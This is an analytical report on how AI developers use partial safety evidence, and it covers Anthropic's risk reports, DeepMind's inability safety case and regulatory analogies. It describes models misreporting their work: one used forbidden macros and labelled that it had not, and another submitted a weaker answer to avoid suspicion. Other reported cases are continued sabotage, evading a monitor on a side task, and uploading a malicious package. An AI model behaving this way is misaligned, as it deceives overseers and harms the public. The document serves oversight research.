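According to Barez and colleagues, researchers need mechanistic analysis, which examines the computations behind a behaviour, to find intentions that a model's outputs hide, to understand how a behaviour arises, to verify that a model lacks a capability, and to guarantee safety on inputs unlike those tested. Current tools are much better at some of these tasks than others.

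Partial readings can sometimes reveal a hidden intention. During its training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, which are stored sets of commands. It used one anyway and added a label saying it hadn't. It gave no reason in its text, but the verbaliser's descriptions of its internal states referred to misleading the grader. Descriptions like these give a developer good reason to investigate, but finding nothing suspicious doesn't show that a model has no hidden intentions.

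The tools have made the most progress in explaining particular behaviours. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, and they found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. In 2025 Potts wrote that he still had no success story for interpretability and safety. The Russian case would count as a modest one, since a reading led researchers to a fault they could confirm independently.

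In another test, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which might have been deliberate deception. The descriptions and a separate circuit analysis both indicated that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that result. References to deception appeared only as it gave the answer. The researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. The partial evidence helped them choose between two explanations but was not conclusive.

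Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one. Behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability, but a model that fails one may be hiding the ability or may need a better prompt. Barez and colleagues argue that only mechanistic analysis can verify absence, but they also warn that such analysis covers little of a model. In their hypothetical example, a team examines 30 per cent of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception, but one could exist in the other 70 per cent. They want teams to report exactly which parts they searched, and not to claim that no such circuit exists.

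Researchers can also try to remove a capability. PISCES, a method that edits the parameters associated with a concept, reduced accuracy on the chosen subject almost to chance. Barez and colleagues caution that some prompts might still bring part of the knowledge back.

Controlling training data tests whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge much more directly than a probe that finds nothing. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. When they later tried to teach the models the missing material, the models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens. This method didn't require understanding the models' circuits. However, other training might still work, and a model connected to the internet could look the information up.

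No current tool can guarantee that a large model will be safe on unfamiliar inputs. Directions that steer a model well on one set of examples often work less well on related tasks, and nothing alerts the developer when they stop working. The compact proofs described earlier provide a kind of guarantee, but only for tiny networks.

### Should researchers aim for complete understanding?

The mixed record has divided researchers over what to work on. In 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott called the search for mechanisms misguided. They doubt that anyone can compress a huge network into an explanation short enough for a person to understand, and would rather study broad patterns across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems without following every molecule. Many probes and steering methods take that approach, so Hendrycks and Hiscott are arguing mainly against tracing circuits piece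 by piece, not against all study of models' internals.

Researchers in Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme also give up complete understanding as an immediate goal. They choose tasks that they can measure on today's models and that resemble problems they expect in more powerful ones. For example, finding a planted goal stands in for finding one that arose naturally. They use whatever method works best, even if it doesn't involve the model's internals. Testing methods on these tasks gives quick feedback and exposes tools that seem to offer insight but don't help, as AuditBench did.

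Critics worry that this approach will reward the wrong research. Tools that examine a model's internals are often expensive and slow to develop, and they are compared with simple prompting on tasks that people can already measure. Researchers could drop work that teaches them something about how models reason before it has had the time it needs. The tools they keep may also provide little understanding. A verbaliser is itself an opaque language model, and nobody can trace which part of the model's internal activity led to which words.

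Leo Gao set out the case for complete understanding in 2025. As Barez and colleagues summarise it, the case depends on the premise that any unexplained part of a model could hide a danger. Some defenders of a halt need the same premise. Gao proposes measuring progress before a perfect account exists. Researchers would begin with loose tests of whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, then make the tests stricter as their methods improve. Some researchers are also training networks with far fewer connections, which should be easier to trace. Potts makes a related argument for deep theory, comparing AI without it to epidemiology without genetics.

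Gao is right that a claim of absence needs much better coverage than present tools provide. But the experiment with filtered data shows that complete understanding isn't the only way to support such a claim, and researchers may not achieve it in time to help with systems that companies are building now. The pragmatic programme is a better basis for decisions about today's models, because researchers can show that a tool is reliable for one kind of fault without explaining everything else. However, the strength of that evidence depends on how closely the practice tasks resemble the real danger. Even if researchers get better at finding planted goals, they still have to show that a goal nobody planted would leave similar traces.

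## How has partial evidence been used in release decisions?

Companies release models on partial evidence, and two have published their reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to examine. In April 2026 Anthropic explained why it considered Claude Mythos Preview safe enough for its own staff and a few customers to use. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company even if it was misaligned.

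*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence about a misbehaving model into means, motive and opportunity. Anthropic argued mainly that Mythos Preview had no motive. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini lacked the means, so its motives didn't matter.

### What Anthropic's argument rested on

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers harm that Mythos Preview might do on its own initiative inside the company, such as sabotaging safety research, planting weaknesses in code or copying its parameters to an outside computer. Anthropic assessed separately whether the model would attempt such harm and whether it could succeed. It judged that the model might manage all six of the routes to harm it examined if the model had enough computing time, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. The verdict that the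 risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models" therefore depended on whether the model would try, and whether it could do so unnoticed.

Part of the evidence was the record of earlier models. Anthropic believes that Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessors could not have hidden bad aims reliably across so much use, so the lack of warning signs suggests that the company's training usually produces sound models. According to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, this reasoning requires experience with an earlier model that was trained in a similar way, is not dramatically less capable, and has shown no significant warning signs. The jump to Mythos Preview was larger than the jumps between earlier releases, so Anthropic gave the argument less weight. Without the argument, the company would have had little basis before testing for judging how likely misalignment was, and its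 conclusion would have had to rest more on the tests.

Anthropic also checked training tasks for rewards that might encourage cheating, and monitored what the model did during training. When it tested a key part of this monitoring on realistic examples of cheating, about 90 per cent triggered enough warnings to count as a severe problem. To find tasks that might reward seeking power, the company asked an early version of Mythos Preview to score every task out of 100. No task scored above 18, and staff read every task that scored above 5. Using the model under investigation as the judge is a little odd, because staff would not have read a dangerous task that it had scored at 3.

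If the training evidence proved unreliable, Anthropic would lose its best reason to think that it had not directly rewarded bad aims. Even if the evidence were reliable, it would not cover aims that leave no visible trace in the data. It had already proved incomplete in an important way when Anthropic first used the model internally. Anthropic admits that it did not know then how much risk the model posed, because the cheating seen in training did not show how the model would behave in real work. Anthropic also found that the grading software could see the model's written reasoning in about 8 per cent of training episodes. This may have taught the model to control what it writes, but Anthropic doesn't know to what extent.

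The tests combined invented scenarios with real use by staff. Anthropic relied more on the real use because models can recognise invented scenarios as tests. It found no sign of a consistent hidden aim, but the model sometimes took reckless steps to finish a difficult task. In fewer than two completions in a million, the model was also dishonest about these steps or tried to make them harder to notice. An outside partner gave an early version a research project in which small acts of sabotage had already begun. That version was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage.

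Anthropic had also tested its auditors on deliberately misaligned models. They caught the earlier ones but missed the most recent, which put faults into code only in conditions that the audit did not reproduce. Other monitoring caught that model's behaviour. A clean audit is therefore evidence that a model does not pursue bad aims in most situations, but much weaker evidence that it never does so in rare circumstances. If the audit results were uninformative, the company would have to rely on evidence from training and from earlier models, and on noticing problems in daily use.

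### Could the model hide its aims?

A clean test result is reassuring only if a misaligned model would have had trouble producing it. Anthropic therefore tested how well Mythos Preview could keep secrets. In one evaluation, the model had to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. When it reasoned at length in writing, it succeeded about 3.8 per cent of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. In another, an investigator could usually get it to reveal a password over a long conversation. Anthropic calls this moderately strong evidence that the model could not reliably carry out complex tasks in secret.

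A misaligned model would have a reason to do badly on these tests. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that Mythos Preview did so on purpose, partly because the side-task scores rose by a plausible amount from one model to the next. But Opus 4.6 did better than Mythos Preview on two of the other tests, which surprised the company. In a separate test of AI research ability, Mythos Preview had several unfairly good answers and submitted a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious.

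This is the support whose failure would do the most damage, because the others depend on it. The record of Opus 4.6 is reassuring only if Opus 4.6 could not hide its aims, and the same is true of the audits of Mythos Preview. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a model is misaligned, that the audit exposes nine in ten misaligned models that can't hide, and that it exposes none that can. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a misaligned model could hide, it passes the audit with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145, and after a pass the chance of misalignment is

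(0.02 × 0.145) / (0.02 × 0.145 + 0.98) ≈ 0.3 per cent

If the chance that it could hide is 50 per cent, the same calculation gives a risk of 1.1 per cent, which is almost four times as high even though the audit results are the same.

Interpretability played a small part in Anthropic's argument about Mythos Preview. The "limited amount" of interpretability work was done on earlier models, and Anthropic mentions it as further reassurance about those models' record. For Mythos Preview itself, Anthropic cites the experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic concedes that it has no direct evidence that this method would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it thinks a situation is real, and it did not use the method in its most realistic audits. Even if every interpretability result were wrong, Anthropic could still point to real use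 by staff, and its conclusion would probably be much the same.

Anthropic lists 21 factors that reduce the risk across the six routes to harm. It rates 11 of them moderate, 10 weak and none strong. Many weak or moderate factors can together give good protection if they fail in different circumstances, but several of these 21 would fail together if the model could hide its aims.

One of Anthropic's calculations also supports less than the company concludes from it. Anthropic argues that a model that attempted harm once would probably try again, giving monitors another chance to catch it. Suppose the model has n good opportunities and acts on each with probability 1/n, the rate most likely to produce exactly one attempt. For large n, the chance of exactly one attempt is about 37 per cent. Anthropic points out that the other 63 per cent of cases involve either no attempt or several. But the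 chance of no attempt is also about 37 per cent, so if the model makes any attempt, the chance that it makes only one is about 58 per cent (37/63). Anthropic adds that a model is unlikely to hit this rate exactly, and a model that acted more often would be more likely to repeat itself. But the calculation can't show how often a model would act, which requires evidence about the model.

### What changed between April and November

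In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". On 24 July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, partly on the grounds that it showed no new worrying tendencies and was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had rated very low. Three weeks later, Anthropic's August report raised its rating for misalignment to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. A comparison with an earlier model carries over any mistake in that model's assessment, so a company that reasons this way has to revisit later decisions whenever it revises the earlier assessment.

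The incident that most concerned Anthropic in its review of such tests involved Claude Mythos 5, which went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the situation as a simulation, but there was clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions.

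That looks more like the recklessness Anthropic reported in April than a hidden aim. It still weakens the April argument, because it suggests that a model's written reasoning can be wrong about what the model is acting on, even when the consequences are serious.

The August report also revised ratings unrelated to misalignment. ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company retroactively worsened its assessment of one chemical and biological risk after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Anthropic kept its rating for automated AI research at "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of the best task-based tests. A test can no longer show that a model is below a dangerous level of ability once models reach the top of it.

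Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos, but was not slowing development broadly. Withholding a model protects customers and the public from some dangers, but it does little about the six routes to harm in the April report, because they all begin with the model's use inside Anthropic.

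Anthropic judged in November that its conclusion still held for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but two developments had affected the most important evidence for it. Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out the steps, which leaves less for a monitor to read. It also acts on a suspicion that it is being tested more often than its predecessors did. Both developments make a clean result less informative than it was in April, though neither shows that the model is misaligned.

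### Why an inability argument can ignore aims

Google DeepMind's argument avoids the hardest question in Anthropic's. A bank doesn't need to know whether a clerk is honest if the clerk can't open the safe. In the same way, an inability argument tries to show that a model could not do the harm even if it wanted to. It has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and at least basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
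2. The model lacks at least one of these.

If both steps are right, the model's aims make no difference. In terms of the decision rule given earlier, some of the internal organisations compatible with the evidence may give the model terrible aims, but under none of them could it carry those aims out. The argument also still holds if the model lacks only one of the two abilities.

The drawback is that the argument stops working as models become more capable. Situational awareness helps an agent work without supervision, and stealth draws on planning and creativity, which customers also want. Developers are therefore trying to build the same abilities that the argument requires a model to lack. DeepMind's case covered only immediate successors that appeared within four months. A developer could hardly use a failed stealth test to show that a model like GPT-6 Astra lacks stealth, since Astra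 can do badly on purpose without being detected.

### What the outside reviewers found

In April 2026, six reviewers whose expertise covered system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They had worked on the review about one day a week for three months. They praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure and possible weaknesses, but also found important gaps.

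Some of the gaps concerned the case's scope. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. The case also did not specify which tools the model would have. A model that could not harm a small research group might do serious damage if it had access to the software behind Android or Chrome.

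The first step in DeepMind's argument was that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same. The reviewers objected that people have caused enormous damage without stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the British economy alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

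Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold, and both incidents were accidents, while much of DeepMind's text is about deliberate scheming. But the safety case's main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, which covers more than scheming. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the idea that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. A misaligned model with the right access might cause such harm with one bad change that nobody checked.

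The second step depended on tests, which the reviewers judged to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it would lack them in use. The stealth tests were partly dependent on one another, so they provided less evidence than the same number of independent tests would have. DeepMind also had not shown that the model was trying its best. A model that deliberately failed both kinds of test would undermine both branches of the argument at once, so having two branches adds less safety margin than it appears to.

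The reviewers concluded that behavioural tests alone cannot give enough assurance for such a high-stakes decision. They wanted a clearer claim, a description of the system and its surroundings, evidence about how the company had developed the model, and a statement of which observations would invalidate the case. Most of this requires no interpretability, and the reviewers did not infer that developers must understand the model completely.

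Their verdict may be harsh on DeepMind because they applied the standards for a deployment decision without being able to establish whether DeepMind had used the case to make one or had published it as research. They also had little contact with the company and set out to show that the system was unsafe, an approach that helps find weaknesses but is poorly suited to estimating how likely harm is.

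### Understanding the model and understanding the case

An executive could follow every step of DeepMind's argument without knowing anything about Gemini's circuits. Deciding to deploy a model requires understanding the argument, and requires knowledge of the circuits only where the argument depends on it. An interpretability researcher who knew the circuits well could still not know which systems the model can reach.

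In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues proposed a way to check whether the person who signs the decision has that understanding. They worry that companies under time pressure can now have AI write a convincing safety case that nobody has properly thought through. Under their method, the signer must understand the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be making rather than another. The signer must be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict how it would change in new circumstances, challenge it and revise it. The signer may rely on experts for some parts, but must say which parts and why those experts deserve trust.

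They also list what they do not understand. For Mythos Preview, the list might have included these entries:

| What the decision-maker does not understand | Does the decision depend on it? |
|---|---|
| How the software that runs the password test works | No, if others have checked that its results are right |
| How the grading error in 8 per cent of training episodes affected the model | Yes, because it may have made the model better at hiding its aims |
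| How the model represents its aims internally | Much less while the model clearly cannot act on bad aims unnoticed, and heavily once that is in doubt |

The last entry shows that the same gap in interpretability can be harmless in one model and a reason not to release the next, even if researchers understand both equally well.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work beside people and which wants an AI agent to write code for its products. They chose the risk that the agent would scheme, because DeepMind's case was available as a possible component. They also had to consider RobotCorp's own situation, including how quickly it could respond after detecting a problem, how much the agent's abilities might grow while the safety claim was still in force, and what would happen to code already in robots it had shipped. Working through the method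 led them to change the system, the safety argument and the decision.

The trial did not test the most distinctive part of the proposal, a set of exercises for decision-makers such as defending the case without help from AI or finding the flaw in a plausible machine-written argument. So nobody knows whether the exercises can distinguish people who understand a case from people who have only learned to talk about it. RobotCorp would also need safety cases from the companies that supply its models, but Barrett and colleagues note that AI developers do not currently provide them to customers.

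### What the companies publish, and what critics want

Anthropic has published the fullest arguments of the three companies discussed here. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came with an internal review and an independent one by METR. Google DeepMind has published one explicit argument and a framework that sets warning levels for dangerous abilities, but the framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. OpenAI has published measurements, some of them unflattering, in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra and its comparison of test results with real use. Such measurements can help outsiders check a claim of safety, but by themselves they don't show which results a decision depended on, or how bad those results would have had to be to stop a release.

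Delaney and colleagues want developers to report on internal use in a common format, which would make these comparisons easier. Laws in California and New York already require reports on such risks but give companies considerable freedom over what to include.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that he was at first sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but now thinks he was wrong, because the company disclosed alarming things that it did not have to. He found the August report moderately reassuring, provided that the company was not leaving out the worst. Outsiders can't easily check that. The public version of the Mythos Preview report omits some passages, though Anthropic's technical staff can read them and the company planned to show them to some external reviewers.

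It is also hard to hold anyone accountable for the ratings. Anthropic's public report on Mythos Preview does not give a probability for "very low", so nobody can later show that the rating was wrong by a factor of ten. In June Anthropic corrected the summary of its report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which gave the alignment risk as "low" where the main text said "very low". The Mythos Preview report has a section on observations that could change the assessment, but it names no specific ones and says only that many findings could make parts of the argument inapplicable to a future model.

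Feakins and colleagues raise a more basic objection from safety engineering, that AI developers tend to finish a model, look for problems and call it safe if they find none. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout development, and testing is only one step in showing that they are safe. Anthropic partly addressed this criticism by checking training tasks before training began. But the criticism still applies to the timing of its assessment of the dangers of internal use, which it published when staff had already been using Mythos Preview widely for six weeks.

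## How much must be known before a use is allowed, and who decides?

Anthropic itself decided both that the risk from Claude Mythos Preview was very low and that this was low enough to go ahead. The second judgement also depends on how much people gain from using the model, what they would use otherwise, how bad a failure would be and who would suffer from it. Drug regulators face the same problem, since a patient with months to live may reasonably accept a risk that someone with hay fever should not.

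### A standard of proof that depends on the disease

A drug regulator can mistakenly approve a drug that has side effects and doesn't work, or mistakenly reject one that does work. Researchers conventionally design trials so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, whatever the disease. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates what that chance should be to minimise the expected harm to patients from both mistakes. The result was 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer, which is much less deadly.

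An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), sets out the calculation. It rates the harm of each mistake per patient from 0 (no harm) to 1 (death). Approving a useless drug rates 0.07, an estimate from American data on harm caused by medical treatment. The rating for rejecting a good drug equals the severity of the disease. To measure severity, Montazerhodjat and Lo add a year's deaths from the disease to the healthy life that patients lost to disability, and divide by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. A disease counts as less severe if doctors can already treat it well.

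If the drug had an even chance of working before the trial, it follows that the regulator should approve it whenever the chance after the trial is above

0.07 / (0.07 + severity)

To be worth approving, a drug would need at least a 9 per cent chance of working for pancreatic cancer and a 58 per cent chance for prostate cancer. A drug with an even chance of working would therefore be worth approving for pancreatic cancer but not for prostate cancer.

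The calculation also includes the harm caused by waiting. A larger trial gives better evidence but delays a good drug for everyone. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that each extra patient per group adds harm equal to 0.004 per cent of the total harm of rejecting a good drug. On that assumption, the best trial has 1,027 patients per group for pancreatic cancer and 2,414 for prostate cancer.

The same reasoning works for an AI model. Let B be the benefit of releasing a safe model, compared with the best alternative, and D the damage from releasing an unsafe one. On average, release does more good than harm only if

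P(unsafe) < B / (B + D)

The developer can accept a risk of up to 10 per cent if the damage would be nine times the benefit, but only about one in a million if it would be a million times the benefit. A decision-maker could use this calculation to choose δ in the probabilistic rule given earlier. If an older model already does the job almost as well, the added benefit is small, so the acceptable risk is lower.

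Even a release that passes this test may be worth delaying. Suppose a safe model would bring 10 units of benefit in its first year, there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is unsafe, and three more months of testing would catch half of unsafe models. The delay would lose about 2.5 units of benefit. If an unsafe model would do 100 units of damage, the extra tests would prevent 0.01 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.5 units of damage on average, so the developer should release now. If it would do 800 units of damage, the tests would prevent 4 units on average, so the developer should wait.

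The FDA has not adopted thresholds that vary like this. It published guidance on Bayesian methods for medical device trials in 2010 but waited until this year to do so for drugs, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026). The first approach in the agency's draft is still to calibrate a Bayesian trial to the usual kind of limit on false positives, according to *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog.

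A regulator also has to consider what the applicant stands to gain. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) models a company whose drug must pass one trial, which a useless drug would pass one time in 200. If approval is worth $100 billion and the trial is assumed to cost $50 million, testing a useless drug brings in $500 million on average, so the company would profit from submitting drugs it expected to fail. An AI developer that can adjust a model and resubmit it until it passes has a similar incentive, so a regulator needs to know about the failed attempts too.

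### Harm that people did not choose or cannot undo

Most people who risk a drug's side effects might also benefit from it, and each of them can refuse it. But someone killed in an attack planned with an AI model's help may never have used the model. If a regulator only adds up harms and benefits, small conveniences for millions of users can outweigh the deaths of a few bystanders. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge this kind of problem even for drugs.

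One remedy is to set a separate limit on the risk to bystanders, however much the users gain. Britain's Health and Safety Executive takes a similar approach to industry. Its 2001 guidance put the highest tolerable risk of death at about 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them.

Irreversible harm is harder to include in the calculation. For a drug, the worst harm counted for any one patient is death, and the number of patients limits the total. There is no agreed figure for the harm of human extinction. Suppose the harm, D, is a billion times the benefit, B, so that the acceptable risk is about one in a billion. An expert who puts the risk at one in 100 million would refuse the release, and one who puts it at one in 10 billion would allow it. No feasible test could show which of them is right, so their opposite decisions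 would rest on guesses.

The formula also treats both releasing a model and waiting as final. A developer who waits can still release the model next year, but one who has published its weights can't take them back. Waiting can also do permanent harm, because a patient may die while a useful diagnostic model is unavailable, but people can estimate that loss and put an upper limit on it. When the possible damage has no such limit, the strict version of the rule, which requires a limit on the harm itself, is a better guide than an average.

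### Permission for a use

Konrad and colleagues argue that the threshold for approval should apply to a particular use, because a model's ability varies so much between similar tasks. A hospital might let a model draft letters but forbid it to diagnose patients unsupervised. Konrad and colleagues accept that knowledge of a model's internals is useful evidence, which they call the open-box principle. The "open-box fallacy" is to make that knowledge the deciding condition. People don't need it when they can check the outputs independently, and it isn't enough when, for example, nobody watches what happens after release.

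They propose six properties in its place, each addressing a known way that deployments can go wrong. An assessor scores each property 1 if it is present and properly documented and 0 otherwise, and the lowest score determines the result. The table applies this to an invented example, a hospital that wants a language model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine.

| Property | Problem it addresses | The hospital's arrangements | Score |
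|---|---|---|---|
| Limited to a stated use | Ability varies between similar tasks | The model sorts messages from adult patients only, and 97 per cent of real messages fit | 1 |
| Independently checkable | A developer's own evidence may be biased | An outside team compared the model's sorting with that of two nurses | 1 |
| Monitored | Performance can change after release | Staff record complaints but do not look for urgent messages marked routine | 0 |
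| Accountable | Somebody has to answer for harm | The medical director is responsible | 1 |
| Open to challenge | Patients notice errors that testers miss | Any patient can have a nurse reread a message within the hour | 1 |
| Revocable | New evidence should be able to end the use | The director must switch the model off if over 1 per cent of "routine" messages prove urgent | 1 |

The average score is 0.83, but the minimum is 0, so the hospital is not allowed to go ahead. The minimum is the better guide here because the director's rule for switching the model off depends on a number that nobody is measuring, so the missing property makes another one useless. The hospital could fix this by having nurses reread 300 randomly chosen messages a month from those classed as routine. If they find no urgent ones, then by the rule of three, at most about 1 per cent of such messages are urgent. Every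 property would then score 1, and the hospital could consider the use but would not have to approve it.

The scoring doesn't determine how strong each property must be. Rereading 300 messages a month may be enough for a model that orders a nurse's messages but far too little for one that decides whether to send an ambulance. Konrad and colleagues leave the remaining risk to the judgement of the institutions involved, which still need a threshold based on the stakes, such as the one for drugs.

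### Surgeons, double standards and hidden aims

Society lets surgeons operate without a theory of how their minds work. Konrad and colleagues point out that it relies instead on exams, supervised practice, records of outcomes, lawsuits and the power to revoke their licences. They think people who insist on understanding an AI model's mechanism before any use are applying a different standard, not a stricter version of the usual one.

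In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues argued that people sometimes demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers, who are also opaque. For example, a judge gives reasons for a sentence, but nobody expects her to explain how her brain reached it. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in some situations, such as automated transport.

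Some differences between surgeons and models justify a higher standard for models. Examiners can assume much about a surgeon that they don't test, because surgeons resemble one another. A fault in a model is also present in every copy, whereas a surgeon treats one patient at a time. And because developers can inspect a model's internal activity, it is more reasonable to ask them to do so. These differences don't justify demanding more transparency everywhere. If an opaque system is safer than the people it would replace, rejecting it for its opacity would lead to more deaths, as London argued about medicine.

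Licensing is also poor at detecting bad intentions. Harold Shipman was a licensed family doctor in England, and a public inquiry found in 2002 that he had killed at least 215 of his patients over more than twenty years. A test of his medical skill would not have revealed this. Statisticians later showed that monitoring his patients' death rates could have raised the alarm years earlier. This supports the case for monitoring, although this kind of monitoring can only detect harm after patients have died.

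Konrad and colleagues accept that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, and they call it necessary where it is the only reliable signal. They still deny that it should be a condition for every use, and cite the gap between knowledge and action that Basu and colleagues reported. That evidence doesn't help them much, because it concerns whether researchers can correct a model. A regulator who wants to refuse permission only has to detect the fault, not know how to correct it.

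Their rule leads to a stricter conclusion than they draw. Suppose a misaligned model could do grave harm in some use, and only internal evidence could reveal the misalignment. Without that evidence, nobody can independently check that the use is safe, so it scores 0 on one property, and the lowest score decides. The rule doesn't require internal evidence for the hospital's message sorter, because nurses can check its work.

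### What the rules require now

The FDA authorises AI medical devices for stated uses. One criterion in its guidance on software that advises doctors is whether a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. A doctor can do that by checking the patient's test results against the relevant guideline, without knowing anything about the model's circuits. The weak point is monitoring after approval. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review of documents for 692 AI devices, which found that only 62 (9.0 per cent) included a prospective study to monitor the device once on sale. Some makers may monitor their devices without mentioning it in these documents, but a regulator who applied the lowest-score rule would have to ask the makers of the other 630 whether they do.

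American credit law requires more explanation than the FDA requires from the maker of a scan reader. A lender that turns someone down must give specific reasons, so it needs to know which facts about the applicant led to the refusal. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that this applies equally to lenders who use black-box algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the law still requires reasons. But the public usually can't find out whether a credit model is getting worse or what would make the lender stop using it.

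New York City's law on hiring software requires an employer to obtain a recent bias audit and publish a summary. Even if the audit shows that the software favours one group, the employer doesn't automatically have to stop using it, and a rejected applicant has no meaningful way to appeal.

The European Union's AI Act also bases most of its duties on how a system is used. It classes certain systems for credit, employment, education, policing and critical infrastructure as high-risk, and their providers must manage risks, keep documentation, allow for human oversight and monitor the systems after release. None of these duties requires them to explain how the model works internally. Most of the duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI inside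 regulated products.

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, which began in August 2025 and which the Commission was given power to enforce from August 2026. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public library of software, perhaps partly because the law's definition leaves unclear what must be reported. Regulators can't learn much from required reports if companies can reasonably disagree about which incidents count.

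### Do people have a right to reasons?

Credit law also reflects a moral claim, largely separate from safety, that people who are refused credit are owed an explanation. Suppose a bank's model is right about 98 per cent of applicants, and it turns down a woman who needs a loan to keep her shop open. She can't learn from that figure whether she is one of the mistakes, what she could change, or whether the bank refused her for a reason it had no right to use. If people are owed such answers, the bank can't provide them by testing its model on another million applicants.

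The claim isn't absolute. Juries in English and American criminal trials normally give no reasons for their verdicts, although defendants get a public trial and can appeal. The claim is strongest where an institution has power over someone. A patient may want to know how a model read her scan, as Chan argued, but a person refused bail has a stronger claim, because the state is locking him up.

Institutions can give people some of the explanations they are owed without looking inside the model. In 2018 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have got the loan if your debts had been £3,000 lower". A bank can find one by changing the inputs and running the model again. But a true counterfactual can still mislead. The same applicant might also have got the loan with a different postcode, and a bank that mentions only her debts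 has hidden the more troubling reason. An auditor can vary every input to a model that takes twenty listed facts, but a model that reads a free-form letter could react to almost anything in it, including the writer's dialect. Giving honest reasons may then require evidence about which internal features affected the decision, or a simpler model of the kind Rudin recommends.

The EU's AI Act gives people affected by many high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Even good interpretability would not guarantee that anyone receives an explanation. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, with cautions, although the tool's maker withheld its method as a trade secret.

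### Who can stop a frontier model?

Safety evidence matters most for frontier models, and so far their developers have mostly judged it themselves. In 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make release conditional on testing by the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over training data, code and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The government would have access to the models' internals but would understand them no better than the developers do.

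The bill covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. That limit may already be too high. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* from IT之家, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer operations than that.

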